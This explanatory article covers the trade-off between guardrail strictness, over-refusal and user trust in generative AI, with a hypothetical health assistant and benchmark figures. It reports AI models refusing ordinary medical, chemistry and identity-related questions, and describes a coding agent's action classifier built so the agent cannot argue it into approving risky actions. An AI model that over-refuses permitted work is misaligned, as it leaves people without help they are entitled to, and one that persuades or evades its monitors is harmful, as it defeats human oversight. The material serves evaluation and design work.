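# Trade-offs between guardrail strictness, iterative feedback and user trust in generative AI

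## Guardrails, feedback loops and user trust: the basic ideas

A guardrail is any mechanism that limits what a generative AI system outputs or does. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, produce text, images or actions on request. Most run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Developers add guardrails to keep these systems from explaining how to make a weapon, for example, or from deleting files the user wanted to keep.

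Guardrails make two kinds of error. A false block is a harmless request that the guardrail refuses, blocks or downgrades. A miss is a harmful request that the system answers, or a harmful output that it releases. When the model itself makes these errors, researchers call them over-refusal and harmful compliance. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter program can avoid both errors only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a fixed list of words, but nobody has one for "do not give dangerous medical advice". The proof does not show how often errors occur in practice, so developers have to measure that.

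An imaginary health-information assistant receives 100,000 requests a day from the public. People ask it about symptoms, medicines and test results, mostly for ordinary reasons. A few want to hurt themselves or someone else, and their questions can look like everyone else's. For example, a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets and a person planning a poisoning may both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous. The company that runs the assistant (its operator) built it on another firm's model and has to decide how strict the guardrail should be. At this volume, each 0.1% of requests is 100 requests a day.

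Guardrails sometimes falsely block medical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 refused exam questions on anatomy, physiology and pharmacology of the kind medical students answer every year. The model also refused to diagnose standard inherited metabolic diseases from routine lists of symptoms.

### Where a guardrail can sit

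Developers can train refusals into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they prefer. If they prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse. Developers can't adjust this behavior with a simple setting, and changing it reliably usually requires more training. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also notes that training examples cover only a sparse sample of what people may ask, and that over-refusal remains a persistent failure. The hardest requests are dual-use, meaning that the same information serves harmless and harmful ends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person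 may be preparing for a holiday or building explosives, and a model that can only comply fully or refuse will handle one of these cases badly.

An easier place to put guardrails is the system prompt, the text that an operator puts ahead of every conversation. The health assistant's system prompt might tell the model never to change a prescribed dose and to give an emergency number when someone describes chest pain. System prompts also contain routine formatting instructions. An article in Lawfare quotes one that tells Claude Opus 4.5 to leave out bullet points on request, and notes that developers can change these prompts rapidly. However, the model may fail to follow them.

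A classifier is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller language model, that takes in a text and returns a verdict or a risk score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier, which receives the user's prompt before the main model does and returns a safe or unsafe verdict with a score for each category of harm. An output classifier examines the draft answer instead. For the paracetamol question, an input classifier can assess only the question, while an output classifier can pass an answer that only advises calling a poison centre. The chip maker NVIDIA's definitions, which appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), add a check on the documents a system looks up before it answers.

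Some AI systems, called agents, use tools to run commands, send messages or change files. A guardrail can check each of an agent's actions before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The check is meant to block that action because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local copies. It uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. Other designs surveyed in *guardscope* (2026) extract rules from an organisation's policy documents and test sequences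 of actions against them. The health assistant would need a similar check if it could order repeat prescriptions.

Most deployed systems combine several of these, and from outside it can be impossible to tell which one caused a refusal. Anthropic had documented a biology and chemistry classifier for Fable 5, aimed at material that could help a malicious actor, but the medical refusals did not fit that description. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* tested the model by sending it questions, which could not show whether the classifier was acting far outside its stated scope or something undocumented was causing the refusals. An operator has to find the layer responsible for a false block before fixing it.

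### How often it intervenes and how much it removes

Constraint strength, or strictness, covers both how readily a guardrail intervenes and how much it restricts when it does. HaloGuard is designed to separate the two. Its classifier only supplies a signal, and the application determines the response.

Developers using Google's Gemini models can change how readily the guardrail intervenes without changing what happens when it does. They set a threshold, the risk score above which the guardrail intervenes. Google's *Safety settings* offers "Block few", which stops content with a high probability of being unsafe, "Block some", which adds medium probability, and "Block most", which adds low probability. At every setting, the request fails with an error and the blocked content is not returned. The score measures the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity. Google gives the example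 that "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would think the slashing worse. A health assistant with one threshold of this kind could block a crude joke about bodies and allow a calmly worded question about poisoning.

Amazon's cloud service lets developers change how much a guardrail removes without changing how often its filters detect something. Suppose a filter for personal data finds an e-mail address in a draft answer. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the developer can have the guardrail replace the whole answer with a standard message, replace only the address with a tag, or leave the answer alone and record the detection.

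Refusal strategies are the ways a system can respond when it does not fully answer a request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic and partial compliance, which gives general information but omits actionable details. A system can also use a fallback, passing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Strictness therefore has no single measure, because how often a system intervenes and how much it withholds can differ. A health assistant that adds a poison centre's number whenever a message mentions an overdose intervenes often but withholds almost nothing. It may do its users less harm than an assistant that intervenes a tenth as often but replies "I can't help with that".

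### Three feedback loops

In a correction loop, the system returns a blocked draft or action to the model, with or without reasons, for revision and a new check. The user may never notice. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for agents in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. Their guardrail examines each planned action and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update", with a written analysis. "Update" is for a legitimate task that has picked up something harmful, such as an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. The analysis then goes into the agent's context, the agent writes a new plan, and the guardrail checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Claude Code similarly returns a blocked command with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.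 Anthropic values this arrangement partly because a false block then leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

In the conversation loop, a user rephrases requests, corrects the system or gives it instructions over several turns, and learns from each response something about what to try next. The parent in the example might add that the child is two years old and weighs twelve kilograms. Google invites such changes in its error message for a blocked request, "Please modify your input and retry". The poisoner can use the loop too, by inventing a child. Any guardrail that becomes more lenient when a user explains has this problem, because it usually cannot check the explanation.

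In a deployment loop, the developers or the operator use ratings, reports, appeals and logs from users to change the guardrail or retrain the model. This takes days or months, and the changes affect all users, including those who never complained. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) treats such adjustment as part of normal operation, with periodic reviews of thresholds based on logs and incidents. Amazon's record-only setting supports the same kind of adjustment before launch, since developers can study what the guardrail would have blocked without affecting customers. However, logs contain the blocked request but seldom what the person did afterwards.

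### What it means to trust such a system

User trust is a user's belief that the system will serve them well where they cannot check it. The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which drew on research about autopilots, factory controls and navigation systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". In this account, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, attitudes lead to intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. People rely on a generative AI system when they act on its output and keep using it.

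Trust and reliance need to be distinguished because reliance also depends on other factors. Operators may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they don't have time to turn it on. People with little confidence in their own skill rely on automation more. Someone who can't get a doctor's appointment may follow the health assistant's advice while doubting it, and a nurse who trusts the assistant may never open it because she already knows the answer. Counting returning users would misjudge how much each of them trusts it.

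Satisfaction is a separate concept that describes how pleased someone is with a response. Zheng and colleagues asked participants separately about satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the system again. Participants liked full answers best, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. An operator who tuned a guardrail only to increase satisfaction would therefore reward some failures to block malicious requests.

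Whether more trust is good depends on how reliable the system is. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust exceeds the system's reliability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost the benefits.

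Chatbot users also trust too much or too little. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (outputs that sound plausible but are false). One participant had once believed "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly. Another, after seeing a single example of a hallucination, wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether. Guardrails can lead to both mistakes. A user of the health assistant may assume that an answer is medically correct because it passed the safety filter, although a filter for harmful content may not check facts. A user who is refused an answer about taking ibuprofen while breastfeeding may decide that the assistant is useless for any question about medicines and go to a forum instead.

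The second user has one level of trust for the whole system, when it should vary between the system's parts. Lee and See would say this trust lacks functional specificity. They also describe poor resolution, where large differences in a system's capability produce only small differences in trust. An average trust score can look right even when both problems exist.

In this account, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers made it (purpose). A refusal bears on all three, because the user did not get help, may not know why, and may wonder whether the guardrail is there to protect them or the company. If that reading is right, an explanation could limit the damage to trust even when the request stays blocked.

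Trust also changes with use. Lee and See describe a closed loop in which people avoid a system they distrust, so they never see it work and their trust cannot recover. Early failures have a lasting effect on trust. A small fault with unpredictable results can lower trust more than a large constant one, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. By analogy, a health assistant that always declines to calculate doses might lose less trust than one that declines occasionally for no visible reason. The evidence for these effects comes largely from simulated industrial plants and vehicles, where operators could usually see a failure, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer about a rash may never find out it was wrong.

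### The problem

A stricter guardrail usually prevents more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. People whose requests are blocked rephrase them, complain, look for a way around the guardrail, switch to another system or stop asking. Some of these reactions reach the developers as ratings and logs and lead them to loosen or tighten the guardrail, which changes who gets blocked next. Other reactions never reach the developers, and some undo the protection that the stricter guardrail was meant to provide. Blocking more requests therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and Anthropic writes in the constitution for its Claude models that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe.

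Claude Code went through this cycle. Its original guardrail asked the user to approve each command or file change, which is about as often as a guardrail can intervene. Users stopped looking at the prompts and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approved 97% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. When the company had 1,053 paid testers work through such prompts and included one plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% stopped it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default, so that most actions run without a prompt and the classifier blocks those it flags as risky.

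## Measuring what a guardrail wrongly blocks and what it misses

An operator learns little from the overall share of requests that a system refuses. A health assistant that refuses 2% of requests might be turning away people who are planning a poisoning, or patients with questions about their own prescriptions. To tell these apart, the operator needs two rates, measured on separate sets of test requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define them as probabilities:

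False-block rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

Miss rate = P(unsafe output | harmful request)

The vertical bar means "given". If a system refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless test requests, its false-block rate is 3%. The second formula counts only unsafe outputs as misses, so a system can respond safely to a harmful request, for example by correcting a false premise, without adding to its miss rate. The first formula counts only refusals, so it leaves out harmless requests that the system passes to a weaker model.

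### From rates to daily numbers

Suppose that 100 of the health assistant's 100,000 daily requests are harmful. A strict guardrail catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it stops 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. A milder guardrail catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.2%. It stops 90 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones, so about 31% of its blocks are correct. Compared with the milder guardrail, the strict one stops five more harmful requests a day and blocks about 800 more harmless ones, or about 160 for each extra catch. Whether the stricter guardrail is worth using depends on how much damage those five requests could do.

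The share of blocks that are correct is the guardrail's precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, which in the terms used here is:

Precision = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-block rate)

Here p is the share of all requests that are harmful. When p is tiny, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that most blocks can be wrong even if the false-block rate is low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that catches 90% of attacks and interferes with only 0.1% of harmless interactions. With one attack per thousand interactions, its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is only 47.4%. Precision also changes with p when the guardrail stays the same. If 1% of the health assistant's requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, about 49%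 of the strict guardrail's blocks would be correct. Operators rarely know p precisely, and *Evaluating Deception* recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of values. Overall accuracy is a worse guide, because if 0.1% of requests were harmful, a guardrail that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Tests of detectors show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of ranking a random attacked run above a random clean one, compared with 50% for guessing. With attacks in 2% of runs, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, was 11.7% when the harmless runs in the test were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all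 easy to mistake for attacks.

### Testing with harmless requests that look harmful

The two best-known tests of over-refusal are both fairly old. One is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others put violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

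Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to words like "kill" and ignored the rest of the sentence.

Llama 2's false-block rate on this test is 38%, or about 60% if partial refusals count. Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, and they counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even a wrong one. Automatic labelling takes less work but makes other mistakes. A program that looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" miscounted a response that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal. It put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, compared with 8.4% by hand.

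For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts to get many more of them. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The final set has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. Judged against expert labels, the voting panel passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. The researchers estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, just under 2% would be afterwards. Differences of a fraction of a percentage point between models on this test may therefore come from labelling errors.

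Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that at least three of the leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of them and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. These rates can be used to compare models, but not to predict how often ordinary users would be refused, because the researchers chose prompts that models had already refused.

By 2024, newer models were answering nearly all of the XSTest questions correctly. More recent tests focus on single subjects. *Health-ORSC-Bench* contains 31,920 harmless but borderline health prompts and has been used to test 30 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. Models tuned heavily for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts, so over-refusal remains a risk for health assistants even with models newer than Llama 2.

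### Do models that refuse more also miss less?

Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most models seemed to achieve safety by refusing more prompts overall.

Al Hasan and Biswas reached a different conclusion in May 2026. They tested 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, on four sets of prompts. These included XSTest and OR-Bench, and a language model judged each response. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the audit left out commercial ones such as GPT and Claude. On OR-Bench, the correlation between the false-block rate and the miss rate was −0.032, which is almost exactly none. A selection of their results shows why:

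| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 fit a trade-off, since each makes few errors of one kind and many of the other. Qwen 2.5 does well on both measures, while Airavata, a model from India, does badly on both. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two kinds of error are "effectively orthogonal", so a model's refusal rate is almost no help in predicting how it handles harmful requests.

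The correlation behind this conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the figures in the paper's full results table give a correlation of about −0.38, which suggests a moderate trade-off, but 21 models are too few to be sure.

The miss rates are also uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, one Llama and one Qwen. Their ratings correlated closely for over-refusal (0.990) but much less for harmful compliance (0.356). The miss rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.11% according to the Llama judge and 1.12% according to the Qwen judge. The judges differed mainly on answers that mixed help with disclaimers. One of the researchers then read 50 cases of disagreement and reported agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge per case, so they should total no more than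 50. The correlation of −0.032 uses the Llama judge alone, and noisy measurements tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

Even a reliable correlation of zero would not show that an operator can tighten a guardrail without wrongly blocking more content. The audit compares different models, while the operator wants to know what happens when one system becomes stricter. Similarly, across twenty brands of a medical test, false alarms and missed cases might be unrelated because some brands are better than others. Lowering the cut-off on any one brand would still produce more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

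Experiments that change one system do find a trade-off between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety instruction to the system prompt of a small Mistral model, its full refusals of unsafe questions rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, and its full refusals of safe ones rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. Cui and colleagues did something similar with four models. All four refused more harmful and harmless prompts, but the sizes of the increases varied a lot. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and about 55 points more of the harmless ones, whereas Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and only about 10 points more of the harmless ones.

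In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of over-refusal inside three small models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. It separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones well, but it classified borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench as harmful. If a model represents harmful and borderline harmless prompts in much the same way, training it to refuse the former will also make it refuse the latter. One existing defence they tested on Llama 3 8B reduced the attack success rate to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of harmless prompts in an over-refusal test.

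An operator can therefore sometimes reduce both errors by choosing a better model, but should expect that making the current system stricter will lead to fewer misses and more wrongful blocks.

Newer models that refuse hazardous requests at similar rates can still differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on the same hazardous and harmless biological items, using safe stand-ins for the hazardous ones. Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the hazardous items and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 declined 76.3% and 6.6% respectively. Haiku 4.5 declined nothing in either group. The margins of error for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap on hazardous items, so the two may be equally cautious there, but their difference on harmless items is far too large to be chance. Comparing only their refusals of hazardous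 items would miss that difference. All three models come from one developer, and a refusal does not prove that the model recognised a hazard.

### What an average rate can hide

A low overall false-block rate can still mean frequent refusals for some groups. Al Hasan and Biswas measured this with hateful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

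Comparing refusal rates between groups can mislead if a larger share of one group's test prompts is hateful, because models refuse hateful prompts more often. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of hateful and harmless prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the correction changed no group's rate by more than 1.16 percentage points.

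They also report that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures support this only weakly. The clearest support comes from Airavata, which produced unsafe output for 8.99% of the hateful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. But DeepSeek-R1 7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, on the same group.

The average can also conceal refusals that depend on wording, where a model refuses one version of a prompt but accepts another with the same meaning. To test for these, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 test prompts. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and calculated how differently it had processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones. They called a refusal severely confused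 if this score reached 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but by this measure 40.88% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's.

That contrast looks larger than it is because the cut-off of 0.75 falls just above Mistral's average score of 0.737 and well above Qwen's 0.670. A slightly different cut-off would give quite different percentages. The researchers also identified refusals by keywords and relied on automatic checks to decide that the prompts were harmless. These problems don't undermine their main point that two models can refuse equally often while one is much more sensitive to phrasing. A parent using the health assistant might get an answer about paracetamol by asking "how much is too much" but a refusal by asking "what is a toxic dose". Inconsistency also weakens protection, because someone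 with bad intentions can try several phrasings.

The framing around a question can matter even more. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same biology prompts to five models under a baseline framing and four alternatives. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of them under the baseline and 86.7% under one alternative. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100% across the framings, but under the baseline it also refused 91.7% of the time on the 12 benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time on the same 12. With so few prompts, these percentages may not hold for biology questions in general. Operators should test a guardrail with the exact system prompt they will deploy and with several phrasings of each question.

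### Test requests and real traffic

Difficult prompts are useful for finding over-refusal. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals, so a test built from them would need to be enormous. But rates measured on difficult prompts apply only to such prompts, and *Evaluating Deception* warns against putting them into the precision formula without adjustment.

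The operator of the health assistant could adjust by measuring ordinary and borderline requests separately. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests are borderline, and that the guardrail blocks 40% of those and 0.05% of the rest. It would then block about 800 borderline requests and 50 ordinary ones a day, for an overall false-block rate of 0.85%. Both rates are needed, because the overall rate hides how often the guardrail blocks borderline requests, while the 40% is almost fifty times the rate for the average user. The operator has to estimate the share of borderline requests from the assistant's own traffic, since no published test contains it.

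Operators can find false blocks in their logs much more easily than misses. With the strict guardrail from the earlier example, staff could find the false blocks by reading all 1,094 requests blocked in one day, though judging the intent behind those requests would be difficult. The five missed requests would be among almost 99,000 that passed, and staff would have to read about 20,000 of these to find one. Operators therefore usually have to measure misses with harmful requests that they write themselves or pay testers to write, and these may not resemble what real attackers send.

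Companies seem to know that published tests are a poor substitute for their own data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that safety benchmark developers working in industry said their companies' evaluations draw on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The developers contrasted this with the fixed tests that researchers publish. Outsiders rarely see the internal results, so they usually can't check whether a company's guardrail works as well on real traffic as its developers believe.

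Published tests for agents are especially lopsided toward measuring safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure only safety, while one explicitly measures over-refusal. An agent that refused every task could score very well on many of those 24. The review also found no benchmark whose developers had checked its results against incidents in deployed systems.

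### Which refusals the guardrail caused

Many tests count a model's own refusals together with those of a filter added by the operator. *BioTIER* (2026), which ran 542 prompts about biological risks ten times each on 52 models, recorded a refusal whenever the provider's interface reported a refusal or a content filter, or the answer was empty. This is a sensible way to compare what users of different products receive, but the combined total doesn't show an operator whether the added filter has any effect. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a guardrail itself produced between 0% and 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the test set-up.

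To avoid this mistake, the operator can run the same harmful and harmless requests with the filter off and then with it on. Suppose the health assistant's model, without any filter, already refuses 85 of the 100 harmful requests and 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Adding the strict guardrail raises the totals to 95 and 999. The filter has stopped 10 more harmful requests, not 95, and has blocked 599 more harmless ones. Some overlap between the filter and the model may be worth having, because the model's provider could change its training without warning. But of the 609 requests a day whose outcome the filter changes, fewer than 2% are harmful.

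## Deciding how strict the guardrail should be

Lowering a guardrail's threshold makes it stricter, so it catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. The right setting depends on how well the classifier separates the two and on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one.

### The curve a threshold traces

Suppose the health assistant's classifier gives every request a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks requests that score above a threshold. A threshold of 0 blocks practically every request, harmful or harmless, and a threshold of 1 blocks none. Each threshold in between produces a catch rate and a false-block rate. Plotting these pairs gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The health assistant's strict and milder guardrails could be two points on the same curve, with the strict one catching 95% of harmful requests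 and blocking 1% of harmless ones, and the milder one catching 90% and blocking 0.2%.

As a guardrail gets stricter, it usually blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. The milder setting blocks about two harmless requests for each harmful one, while moving to the strict setting blocks about 160 more for each additional harmful one. The classifier gives the most obvious harmful requests its highest scores, so lowering the threshold blocks requests that look increasingly like ordinary ones.

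Changing the threshold moves the guardrail along the curve, while a better classifier shifts the whole curve, so the guardrail catches more at the same false-block rate. To tell these effects apart, researchers hold one rate fixed and compare the other. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this with classifiers Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more at the same false-block rate.

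Better training examples also improve the trade-off between catching harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues generated their training data from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and allow. The allowed list includes the chemistry of baking, fireworks and common medicines. Adding examples from that list improved the classifiers' catch rate by over 40% at the same false-block rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a similar method, pairing each harmful category with closely related harmless examples.

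### When a block costs less than an answer

The curve shows which combinations of errors are possible, but choosing among them requires a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of answering a harmful request and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

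p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The blocking threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false block. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the guardrail should block any request with more than a 1 / (1 + 99) = 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / 10,000, or 0.01%.

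These two ratios lead to opposite choices for the health assistant. The strict guardrail blocks about 804 requests a day that the milder one lets through, and five of them (0.6%) are harmful. At a ratio of 99, the operator should let these requests through, because 0.6% is below 1%. At a ratio of 9,999, the operator should block them all.

A guardrail against catastrophic misuse can be working as intended even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless. If its operator thinks that helping someone make a nerve agent is at least 9,999 times as bad as refusing a chemistry student, the operator would be right to block requests that have a 0.01% chance of being harmful, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 such requests would be harmless.

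A guardrail with a 0.01% threshold does not have to block a large share of requests, though. If one request in a million comes from someone trying to build a weapon, a request has to look about 100 times as suspicious as average to reach the threshold, and a good classifier will score few harmless requests that high. For the health assistant, 0.1% of requests are harmful, so an average request is at ten times the threshold. The guardrail could let through only requests that the classifier scored as less than a tenth as suspicious as average. A ratio of 9,999 would make sense there only for the rarest and worst requests.

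### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The rule depends on how much harm a false block and a miss each do, and nobody can look up either figure. Two people who agree on a classifier's accuracy will set thresholds a hundred times apart if one judges a miss to be 99 times as harmful as a false block and the other judges it to be 9,999 times as harmful. The harm also varies by request. A false block delays a student by a few minutes, but it could also delay a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets. A miss does less harm if the person could have found the same answer in a library.

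A false block harms the blocked user and a miss harms its victims, while the operator bears part of the loss from both through lost customers or lawsuits. An operator that counts only its own losses could be too strict, because one publicised poisoning may hurt it more than thousands of users quietly leaving. It could also be too lax if victims can't trace the harm back to the assistant. The rule also lets many small losses outweigh one very large one, which some people would reject when the large loss is a death.

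The probabilities are also unreliable, so a score of 0.01 may not mean that 1% of requests with that score are harmful. An operator can check by having staff label requests with similar scores, but near a threshold of 0.01% they would have to read about 10,000 requests to expect to find a harmful one. A classifier that was accurate at launch can get worse as users change their topics, slang or language. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% without producing an error signal, because nobody is labelling the requests as they arrive.

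Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. It detected 86.8% of artificial changes, after about 40 prompts on average. On varied production traffic, its false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless he recalibrated it. The artificial changes mostly consisted of replacing harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test does not show that the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

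The rule also assumes that a block prevents the harm. Suppose that a share r of the people with harmful requests get the same help from another system after a block. Blocking then prevents only the remaining share of the harm, and the threshold becomes

p > C_block / (C_block + (1 − r) × C_miss)

If the ratio is 99 and r is one half, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. Harmless users may also go elsewhere, and if the parent turns to a chatbot that invents doses, the false block does more harm than the operator assumed. Both effects favour a looser guardrail, but operators can seldom measure either from their logs.

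Developers can avoid estimating how much worse a missed harmful request is than a false block by setting a limit on false blocks and catching as many harmful requests as possible within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the one that caught the most while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They allowed up to 5% on single-turn WildChat requests and up to 5 extra percentage points on OR-Bench. Such limits still imply an estimate. If catching the last harmful request within the limit required 160 false blocks, the developers have in effect decided that a miss is at least 160 times as bad as a false block.

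### What Anthropic's weapons classifiers have cost

Sharma and colleagues' paper dates from January 2025 and describes systems that Anthropic has since replaced, but it shows how much strict guardrails can vary in the traffic they wrongly block. Their prototype put catching misuse first and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then expanded the list of harmless topics, added training data and recalibrated the thresholds. With the same weapons rules as the prototype, the improved classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic and also let less misuse through, so the trade-off curve had shifted. It is uncertain how much less they let through, because the researchers reused attempts that testers had aimed at the prototype.

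Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

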